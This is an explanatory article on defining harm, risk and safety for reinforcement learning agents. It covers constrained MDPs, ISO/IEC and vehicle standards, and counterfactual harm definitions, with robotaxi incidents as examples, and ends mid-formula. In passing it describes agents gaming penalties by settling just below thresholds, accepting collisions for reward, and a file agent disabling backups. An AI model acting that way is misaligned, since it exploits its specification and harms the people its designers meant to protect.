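# Defining risk, harm and degrees of safety for reinforcement learning agents in the real world

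## What harm, hazard, risk and safety mean, and how a learning agent is given a limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score. It suits problems where behaviour is easier to grade than to spell out step by step. Researchers have tried it for self-driving cars, surgical robots, managing energy systems and fine-tuning the language models behind chatbots.

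Mistakes in these settings can hurt people. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists outcomes that designers want to rule out, such as a robot injuring someone, a power-grid controller damaging the grid, or a question-answering system misleading a user about a medical emergency. Trial and error adds to the danger, because the program has to try things before it can learn that they are bad. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced simulated test tasks, describes a factory robot arm that is learning to assemble widgets and may at first flail about and hit people working nearby. A barrier around the arm would protect them, but nobody can put one around a car in traffic, so the car's designers have to write down what it must not do in a form a program can compute, and the program won't be trained to avoid anything they leave out.

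### Reward, cost and budget

In a driverless taxi, the *agent* is the program that chooses the car's actions one after another and learns from their results. At any moment the car and its surroundings are in some *state* (where everything is, how fast it is moving, where the passenger wants to go), and the agent picks an *action*, such as braking or changing lane. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. A policy may involve chance, so in the same state the agent might brake nine times in ten and swerve once. *Reward* is a numerical score, here ten points for each completed trip, and training pushes the agent to collect as much of it as possible.

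If this is the only reward, a collision lowers the agent's total only through the trips it prevents. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns against relying on a penalty to prevent collisions, because an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more points elsewhere.

Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose a taxi that drives carefully completes 20 trips a day and causes 0.01 collisions on average, while one that drives aggressively completes 26 trips and causes 0.05. With 10 points per trip and a fine of 100 per collision, careful driving scores 199 a day and aggressive driving 255, so the agent learns to drive aggressively. Careful driving scores higher only if the fine exceeds 1,500, or 3,000 if the company doubles the points for a trip. The company wanted something like "no more than one collision in fifty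 days", but it can't work out what fine would achieve that without knowing which driving styles are available and what each of them earns.

The *constrained Markov decision process* lets designers state the limit itself. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and three further ingredients: a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a cost $c(s,a)$ that measures how unsafe that is, and a budget $d$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before.) The agent's task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

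$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The agent must maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below $d$. Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later amounts count for less. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call this limit on expected cost the most widely adopted one in the field, though Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue several others. In the test tasks of Ray and colleagues, the cost is 1 whenever the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. They left the human designer to choose the budget $d$.

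Designers keep cost separate from reward because nobody can check before training how large a penalty will produce the safety they want. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. A separate cost may also carry over from one task to the next, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

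This scheme still uses a fine, but the training procedure works out its size. In OpenAI's version of the taxi example, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. The usual update is $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d))$, where $\lambda$ is the current fine, $C$ is the policy's measured cost, $d$ is the limit on that cost and $\eta$ is a small step size. The fine rises while $C$ is above $d$ and falls when $C$ is below it. Bista describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the constraint, and cautions that the agent can break the limit while $\lambda$ is still settling.

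Fixed and adjustable penalties for cost gave different results on *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. Averaged over the levels, an agent that ignored cost kept within the budget on 12% of the tasks. Subtracting cost from reward at a fixed rate raised this to 50%, and an adjustable penalty raised it to 96%. The gap between the two penalties was widest on the hardest level, at 25% for the fixed one and 100% for the adjustable one. But Tomilin and colleagues found that the method with the adjustable penalty failed to reach high rewards. With another constrained method, avoiding hazards did not reduce performance much. In one episode of a navigation task, an agent trained with that method steered around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while an agent without constraints cut straight through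 them and reached 33.

A limit on an average can make it optimal to act at random. If the invented taxi is allowed an average of 0.02 collisions a day, careful driving uses only half of that limit. The best policy is therefore to drive aggressively on one day in four, chosen at random, which brings expected collisions to exactly 0.02 and raises daily reward from 200 to 215. No fixed fine per collision singles out this policy. With a fine below 1,500 the agent always drives aggressively, above 1,500 it always drives carefully, and at exactly 1,500 every mixture scores the same. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a two-state case in which a policy that tosses a weighted coin beats every policy that does not. It concludes that merging the constraint into a single reward fails in general, even with the ideal weight. The post also concedes that it is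 hard to persuade people to accept randomised behaviour in applications such as driving, where they will ask who is accountable for it.

A taxi that drives aggressively one day in four is within the limit set by the formula. Whether it is safe depends on how $c$ and $d$ were chosen, which the formula does not specify.

### From harm to safety

Safety engineers have a vocabulary for this part of the problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish Guide 51 for people who write safety standards. ISO/IEC confirmed its third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), in July 2025, so its definitions still stand.

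These definitions build on one another. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm; for the taxi, the moving car is one. *Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. *Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. *Safety* is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

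The Guide breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the taxi, these might be how often people cross in front of it, how often it fails to brake for them, and how often they get out of the way in time. A designer can lower the risk without changing the brakes, for instance by routing the car away from a school when the school day ends. The breakdown also explains the Guide's note that a small number of accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk, since pedestrians may have avoided being hit by moving quickly.

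Risk is a matter of degree. One policy can carry slightly more risk than another, and in principle someone could measure the difference. A policy is "safe" if its risk falls within a limit that people set according to their values. The ISO/IEC Guide bases this limit on the values of society, the balance between the ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands the product has to meet, and considerations such as cost-effectiveness. It also calls for a review of the limit when technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. A taxi that was safe last year can therefore be unsafe this year with no change to its software, because a cheap new sensor has come on the market and people no longer accept the old level of risk.

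In the constrained problem, expected cost corresponds only loosely to risk, and the budget only loosely to tolerable risk. If $c$ gave every harmful event a number for its severity, expected cost would add up probability times severity, which is one way to combine the two; the Guide leaves the method open. When $c$ is 1 for any unsafe contact, expected cost does not reflect severity, and a scraped bumper counts as much as a death. In *CRAX*, a policy counts as safe when its cost per episode stays below 25. This threshold is useful for comparing algorithms, but it was not based on a society's values, and an agent that meets it may still enter hazard zones regularly.

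The Guide says that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas the term properly covers only recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. It therefore recommends against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where they add no information, and suggests naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", or "slip resistant" rather than "safe" floor-covering. The same advice applies to agents. Calling a policy "safe" hides what its designers limited and by how much. If it is described as "a policy with at most 0.02 expected collisions a day", readers can see the limit and notice that it covers neither near misses nor emergency braking that throws passengers about.

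### The same chain in two vehicle standards

Everything later in the chain depends on the first link, which standards define differently. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions in the main standards for automated cars. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles, which concerns the dangers that arise when a system malfunctions. UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles as whole systems.

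| | Guide 51 | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Injury to people; damage to property or the environment | Physical injury to people | "Loss": injury or death of people or animals; damage to property or the environment |
| What safety is | Freedom from intolerable risk | Absence of unreasonable risk | Acceptable risk for the whole system after mitigation |
| What draws the line | Current values of society | "Valid societal moral concepts" | The safety case |

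A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Under UL 4600, the people who write the safety case also define "safe", which, as Koopman and Widen point out, gives them considerable latitude. Society's values still matter, but the writers decide how the definition reflects them.

An incident in their paper shows why the first row of the table matters. A robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. If no one was injured, the event itself involved no harm under ISO 26262's definition, but under UL 4600's, the spoiled concrete and any damage to property count as a loss. If a designer turned the narrower definition into a cost function, a route that wrecks a fence or kills a dog would have the same cost as one that does neither, and an agent maximizing reward would take whichever was faster.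 The narrower definition is defensible in its own setting, where a human driver was there to watch for hazards like wet concrete, and Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 26262 may keep more restrictive terms even as they propose broader definitions for driverless cars. They too prefer to speak of "acceptable safety" rather than call a vehicle "safe".

The standards also differ in whether they add risks together. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry in practice assesses hazards one at a time under ISO 26262 and considers the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 addresses the risk of the whole system and strongly recommends summing it across hazards. A vehicle with a hundred small risks could therefore be considered safe under the industry's approach even if its total risk is too high under UL 4600.

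### The decisions that fall to the designer

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only relocates the problem, since a mistake in the cost function can make an agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues, who report the objection, answer that designers can learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards. The critics are right that someone still has to define what counts as unsafe, but separating costs from rewards puts that definition where other people can find and dispute it.

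For the taxi, the designer must first decide what counts as harm and what baseline to measure it against, perhaps a competent human driver or no taxi at all. The designer then chooses which events count as violations, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and whether violations are pass-or-fail or graded, so that clipping a mirror and hitting a cyclist get different numbers. The designer also has to decide how to combine likelihood and severity, and whether it matters who bears the risk. It makes sense to set a budget for a whole run of driving only after these choices are made. Any cost function written by hand will leave things out, so the designer must look for the gaps, decide how far people's labels, comparisons and demonstrations can fill them, and keep checking the definition against what the car does on the road.

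## Deciding what counts as harm and what it is measured against

If a patient takes a medicine and dies, most people would say the medicine did harm if the patient would have recovered without it, but few would say so if the disease would have killed the patient anyway. The outcome is equally bad in both cases, and the only difference is what would have happened without the medicine. A designer who wants an agent to treat the two cases differently therefore has to specify a baseline to compare the outcome with.

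The ISO/IEC definition of harm as injury or damage does not specify a baseline to measure harm against. It resembles a philosophical view that harming people means causing them pain, disease, disability or death. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that this view does not count it as harm when a thief takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot, because the winner is still well off. They start instead from the *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely accepted definition of harm. On that account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

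### A formula for harm

An agent that had not performed one action would have done something else, and the account leaves open what. Richens and colleagues fill the gap with a baseline action (they call it the default), which anyone asking about harm has to name. For a new drug it might be a placebo, and for a doctor accused of negligence, standard clinical practice. The harm that an action $a$ caused is then

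$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}\,dy^* .$$

Here $x$ is the context, everything relevant that the action could not influence, such as the patient's medical history. $y$ is the outcome that followed, $\bar a$ is the baseline action, and $U$ is the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The factor $P$ is the probability that the outcome would have been $y^*$ under the baseline, given what actually happened. The next factor is how much better off she would have been in that case, and the "max" sets it to zero if she would have been no better off. The integral averages over all the outcomes the baseline might have produced.

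Nobody can observe $P$ directly, because a patient can't both receive a drug and go without it. Calculating $P$ requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each person's outcome from the action and from hidden factors such as genes. The modeller infers from what happened which hidden factors the person probably had, then runs the equations again with the baseline action instead of the real one.

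Benefit, $b$, has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Averaging over possible outcomes gives the harm and benefit to expect before acting, and Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a,x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x].$$

The gain in expected utility over the baseline equals expected benefit minus expected harm. If $z$ is the difference in utility in a single case, the benefit is $\max(0,z)$ and the harm is $\max(0,-z)$, so benefit minus harm is $z$. Averaging over cases gives the result. An agent that only maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, and will cause any amount of extra harm if it brings an equal amount of extra benefit.

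### Two treatments that save equally many patients

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and causes a fatal allergic reaction in the other 20%.

In their model, three hidden traits vary independently across patients. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Under treatment 1, a patient dies only if she is both resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Under treatment 2, she dies if she is allergic, which also has probability 0.2. With no treatment as the baseline, 1,000 patients divide as follows.

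| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 100 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 200 | 100 |
| Benefit minus harm | 300 | 300 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies on it lacked robustness and would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who are allergic but robust. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, as the theorem requires. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but an agent rewarded for survival has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for harm, so that the agent maximises $U-\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is its *harm aversion*. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so the agent prefers treatment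 1 for any positive $\lambda$.

The 10% figure is correct only if the traits are independent. If all the allergic patients were people the disease would have killed, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if they were all robust, it would harm 20%. A trial comparing treatment 2 with no treatment would show 80% survival with the treatment and 50% without it in all three cases. So a designer has to know or assume something about how the disease and the drug work that outcome data alone won't provide. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observers also cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful an AI system believes its own decisions to be.

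### Failing to help

Without a stated baseline, the comparative account counts too many things as harm. In a standard philosophical example, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so by that account she harmed him, though most people would say she merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues answer that the natural baseline is Alice keeping her clubs, so she harms no one by keeping them. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the baseline becomes handing the clubs over, and keeping them is a harm. Similarly, a doctor who gives nothing when guidelines call for treatment 1 harms 30% of patients compared with following the guidelines, while a passer-by with no duty of care who also gives nothing harms none. Their conduct and the resulting deaths are the same, but the verdicts differ because people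 expect different things of a doctor and a passer-by. The formula doesn't specify those expectations, so whoever picks the baseline also decides what the agent owes people.

### Harm that something else would have done anyway

Suppose Alice robs Bob of his clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob ends up without clubs either way, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without Alice's theft reveals no harm. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. Richens and colleagues deal with it by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve did not rob Bob, so they compare Alice's theft with a case in which neither woman robs him and he keeps his clubs.

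Richens and colleagues do not hold such things fixed in every case. They think a thief who takes one dollar from Bob harms him, even if this prevents a better thief from taking two. But they think someone who shoots a captive dead to spare him death by torture does not harm him, at least in the morally relevant sense. The equations for the two cases are the same, so they conclude that asking whether an act harmed someone can mean asking about the act by itself or about everything that followed from it.

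In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think this leaves the modeller too free to tailor the answer. By their definition, an action harms a person if she ends up below a *default utility* and the action is an *actual cause* of her getting that outcome instead of a better one. The default utility is a baseline level of wellbeing and need not correspond to any particular action. An action is an actual cause of an outcome if changing the action would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they really were. Alice's theft qualifies without any special provision, because the definition always allows the modeller to hold fixed that Eve did not rob Bob.

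In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which they expanded in 2026, the same three authors turn the definition into an amount. If the action led to outcome $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d_h,\,u(o'))-u(o)\big),$$

where $u$ is utility and $d_h$ is the baseline level. If several alternatives qualify, the largest value counts. The "min" keeps an agent from being charged for what it could not have provided. In their example the customary tip on a restaurant bill is 20 dollars, but Alice has only 5 dollars on her and leaves 1. She has harmed the waiter by 4 dollars' worth of utility, not 19.

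The choice of baseline level can reverse a decision, just as the choice of baseline action can. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures her completely but may kill her. If the baseline is full health, the operation causes less expected harm than the medicine as long as its risk of death is below one half. If the baseline is 0.5 because she has grown used to the medicine, the medicine causes no harm. An agent that only minimised harm would then refuse the operation even if its risk of death were one in a million.

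The 2026 version also lets the designer replace the single level with an interval from $d_h$ to $d_b$. An outcome below the interval can be a harm, one above it can be a benefit, and one inside it is neither. For example, if everyone expects a birthday present worth between 15 and 20 dollars, only a cheaper one harms the child and only a more expensive one counts as generous. For a taxi, the interval could cover arriving a few minutes early or late. Richens and colleagues have no such interval, and their theorem depends on measuring harm and benefit from the same point.

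### How 0% and 10% become 16% and 20%

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the baseline and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Changing one part of the calculation at a time shows where the new numbers come from.

| Method | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would the patient have lived with no treatment? | 0% | 10% |
| Would she have lived under any other option? | 16% | 16% |
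| The same, also counting deaths where the treatment pre-empted the disease | 16% | 20% |

The 200 patients in 1,000 who die on treatment 1 would all have died untreated, but 160 of them (80%) are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it. The other 40 would have died whatever the doctor did. This is still true when other facts are held fixed, because treatment 1 did not affect their disease.

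Of the 200 patients who die on treatment 2, 100 would have lived untreated. Another 60 would have died untreated but lived on treatment 1, which brings the total to 160 here as well. The remaining 40 would have died under every option, but treatment 2 killed them before the disease could. If the modeller removes the treatment while holding fixed that the disease did not kill them, they live. The treatment is therefore an actual cause of their deaths, and the total rises to 200.

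Widening the comparison to every option therefore removes the difference between the treatments, and only pre-emption restores it. Both teams rank treatment 1 as less harmful, Richens and colleagues because treatment 2 kills people who would otherwise have lived, and Beckers and colleagues because it also kills some people whom nothing could have saved.

### The dispute between the two definitions

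Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against no treatment, a hospital does no harm by treating nobody. They add that an agent would then prefer no treatment to treatment 2. This would be absurd, they argue, if treatment 2 were the only one available, because it saves 30 more patients in every hundred than no treatment does.

An agent that minimised harm alone would choose that way. Richens and colleagues instead maximise $U-\lambda h$, which scores treatment 2 higher than no treatment if $0.8-0.1\lambda > 0.5$, or $\lambda < 3$. But they consider a large $\lambda$ appropriate in medicine, and in their drug-dose experiment they try 10 and 100. At either value the agent would withhold treatment 2 and let more patients die, so the objection still applies to a strongly harm-averse agent with this baseline.

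Statisticians and causality researchers disagree in much the same way about precision medicine, as Beckers and colleagues recount. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl want doctors to give harm an extra weight $\lambda$, in effect treating only if the probability of benefit is more than $1+\lambda$ times the probability of harm. Treatment 2 benefits 40% of patients and harms 10%, so it meets this condition only if $\lambda$ is below 3.

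Another objection involves a doctor who follows the guidelines and causes a rare allergic reaction worse than the original illness. If the baseline is following the guidelines, the doctor's action matches it and the measured harm is zero, even though the patient was plainly harmed. Richens and colleagues reply that a baseline is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, they say, we should compare giving it with giving no drug. The reply is sound, but it means that one event may need several baselines, while a designer writing a cost function has to choose one or say how to combine them.

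Richens and colleagues argue, in turn, that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer watches a soldier drown within range of two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead, as he would have been if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if the modeller supposes that the officer had gone in, and holds fixed that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired, the soldier survives. The rival definition therefore counts the officer's decision as an actual cause of the death, and as a harm. Holding facts fixed gives a doubtful answer here, although it gave the right one about Alice's robbery. Richens and colleagues also dispute the 16% for treatment 1. They point out that when a medicine works less well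 than another for some patients, doctors usually call it less effective for them, and reserve "harmful" for medicines that do worse than no treatment.

Researchers also disagree about whether harm can be computed in practice. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is intractable in the worst case, with a running time that probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Richens and colleagues say that this rules the definition out for most machine learning, where doses and outcomes vary continuously and no program can list them all. The 2026 reply is that many real cases involve few variables, that symmetries simplify large ones, and that the plain "would it have happened otherwise?" test often suffices and is much faster. That seems adequate for a crash inquiry, which can take weeks to examine a handful of variables, but less so for training,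 where a program may need a harm score for millions of separate actions. The formula of Richens and colleagues takes less computation, but it also needs a causal model, and they worked it out only for single actions, leaving sequences of actions as an extension.

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom both teams cite, would abandon the whole effort. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. A designer could follow him by writing a cost function that counts deaths and never mentions harm. Such a function gives treatments 1 and 2 the same cost, which may be acceptable in some applications. A designer who thinks doctors are right to prefer treatment 1 needs some comparison with what would have happened, whatever name it goes by. (Richens and colleagues also prove that objectives without such comparisons can become harmful when conditions change.)

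### A car that hits the barrier

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car on a motorway. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead that it would hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert him. It steers into the safety barrier, which injures Bob less severely than the collision would have. We can set his utility at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the barrier and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

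With "do nothing" as the baseline action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives no harm and a benefit of 0.5. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the car did harm Bob if the baseline is a level of wellbeing in which he is unhurt. The car did not hit the stationary vehicle, and if the modeller holds that fixed and removes the swerve, Bob is unhurt. They add that this is not *strict harm*, because the only real alternative was worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the vehicle and back into his lane. If alerting him counts as an option and he is right about his driving, the car did him strict harm.

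These utilities also show why a harm score alone is not enough to choose the car's action. In the formula from *Quantifying Harm*, hitting the barrier scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Hitting the vehicle also scores 0.5, because the best available alternative was the barrier. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, with "do nothing" as the baseline, both score zero. Under either definition, a car that only minimised harm would have no reason to prefer the barrier. It needs either the utilities as well, as in $U-\lambda h$, or a score that counts only strict harm, which is 0 for the barrier and 0.5 for the vehicle.

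### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

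Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, and Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit. In the harm formula, the modelled driver was the baseline, and the car's conduct left the girl better off than that baseline.

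Philip Koopman, whose work with Widen compared the vehicle standards, rejects that baseline. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues for comparing the car with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. Children often run out between cars at school drop-off, so such a driver would have taken extra care before any child came into view. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that the driver might even have taken another route. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US road-safety regulator is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the time, the place and the children nearby.

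The disagreement is largely about when the comparison begins. Waymo starts it when the girl appears, so the car's speed of 17 mph is part of the context $x$, and the modelled driver starts at the same speed. Koopman starts it earlier, so speed and route are part of the action $a$, and the baseline driver may choose different ones. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's system, draws the same distinction between avoiding a conflict and responding to one, and measures only the response. Nobody has published an estimate of how fast Koopman's driver would have been going, so it is unknown whether the girl would have been better off with that driver, or by how much.

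Waymo (2026) has since introduced a new reference driver, developed with TU Delft, which can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. That brings the company's baseline closer to the one Koopman wants, though the announcement includes no new figure for Santa Monica. Others consider any human baseline too lenient. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "still an unpleasant concept". Because the car was empty, one could also compare the collision with no trip at all, and by that baseline the car did harm whatever its speed.

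### Questions that fix a baseline

The same choices arise for agents that act only in software. Suppose a company lets an agent delete old files from a shared drive, and an employee loses a file she needed. The designer has to answer these questions before anyone can say whether the agent harmed her.

1. *What would have happened instead?* If the baseline is that nobody deletes anything, every lost file counts. If it is the clear-out that a technician used to do each month, only the files that the technician would have kept count.
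2. *When does the comparison begin?* The agent may have switched off the backups a week earlier. A comparison that starts at the deletion treats the missing backup as part of the context, and the agent does not answer for it.
3. *Which alternatives were open to the agent?* It could perhaps have asked the employee first. If the designer leaves that option out, the agent may appear to have done the best it could.
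4. *Does it matter that something else would have caused the same loss?* If the disk was going to fail that night, a plain comparison over the following week finds no harm, while a definition based on actual causes does.
5. *How much worse off must someone be, and by whose judgement?* A file that takes ten minutes to restore might fall inside the neutral interval. The employee and the company may disagree about that, and the designer has to decide whose utility the formula uses.

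## Deciding what counts as a violation

Working out whether an action harmed someone takes a baseline and a causal model, and a training program may have to score millions of actions. Most designers therefore give the agent something simpler to avoid, namely an event that sensors or software can register. Such an event is a *violation*, and it costs the agent the same whether or not anyone gets hurt. In its plainest form the cost is

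$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g(s,a)>\tau \text{ and no exception applies,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $g$ is a quantity the system can measure, such as speed or force, and $\tau$ is a threshold. To get to this formula from a harm that nobody wants, a designer has to list the hazards, choose $g$, set $\tau$ and write the exceptions.

### Listing the hazards

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must stop and stay stopped. The harm to prevent is a car hitting a child. The hazard is a car moving past the bus while children may be crossing where the driver can't see them.

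Legislators have already written that hazard down, but many others exist only in people's heads. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that operators and product managers often assume safety constraints without specifying them. They don't count cases, but the claim is easy to believe. A warehouse manager who wants a robot to stack pallets is unlikely to mention that it must keep the fire exit clear. Old records may not help either, because, as they also point out, violations tend to be very rare in a system's logs. If the staff have always kept the exit clear, the logs contain no blocked exit for the robot to learn from. (Designers can try to recover such unstated rules from people's behaviour, which is a subject of its own.)

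A hazard missing from the designer's list tends to come to light through outside complaints, while the system's own records show no problem. For example, a robotaxi that meets a situation it can't handle may stop where it is to avoid a crash. If the list contains only crashes, stopping in front of a fire engine doesn't count as a violation. Koopman and Widen recount that San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt a person, but they delayed crews and diverted their attention from emergencies.

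Even a diligent designer won't list every violation. Koopman and Widen warn that driving may involve a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare, so testing before release misses many of them. One of their examples is a robotaxi that dragged downed power lines and emergency-scene tape along a street.

### Choosing something to measure

Contact is easy to define, but by the time a sensor detects it, the harm may already have happened. Measuring force distinguishes a brush from a crushing blow, but it also requires contact. Distance and speed give earlier warning but can also cause false alarms, since a car can pass close to a parked bus without endangering anyone. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention several other quantities that a physical system may need to limit, including temperature and battery level.

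For the school bus, the natural choice is the car's speed while the bus's signals are active. A car can measure its own speed well, but it can misjudge whether the signals are active. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without crashing.

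The car applied the right rule to incorrect information. According to that information, it committed no violation, but video from the scene shows that it did. A designer who counts violations using only the agent's own perception will miss those caused by perception errors, so the designer needs a second source, such as the cameras on the bus.

A distance rule can fail in the same way. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus, tracked only its front half and drove into the back half. If the car had measured its distance to the front half, it would have found plenty of room.

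### Setting the threshold

Traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, so the legal threshold is a speed of zero. Tesla programmed its driving-automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a safety recall.

A badly placed threshold can be hard to notice, because an agent that gains reward by going faster will tend to settle just below it. If a taxi's designers penalized it only for passing a school bus at more than 5 mph, the taxi could learn to pass at 4.9 mph and never commit a violation. The designers would have to look at the distribution of the taxi's speeds near buses to notice the problem.

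Some thresholds come from measurements on people. In 2016, ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work beside people, and in 2025 it added those rules to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The specification's pressure limits are based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers until it began to hurt. A robot therefore violates the limits at around the onset of pain, before it injures anyone.

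The 2016 specification also limits force. It allows 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kg) when a robot squeezes a hand or the chest, and twice that in a brief impact from which the person can recoil. A designer can turn the impact limit into a speed limit, which the robot can check before it touches anybody. The calculation treats the body part as a spring and assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it:

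$$\tfrac12\,\mu v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\left(\frac1{m_H}+\frac1{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

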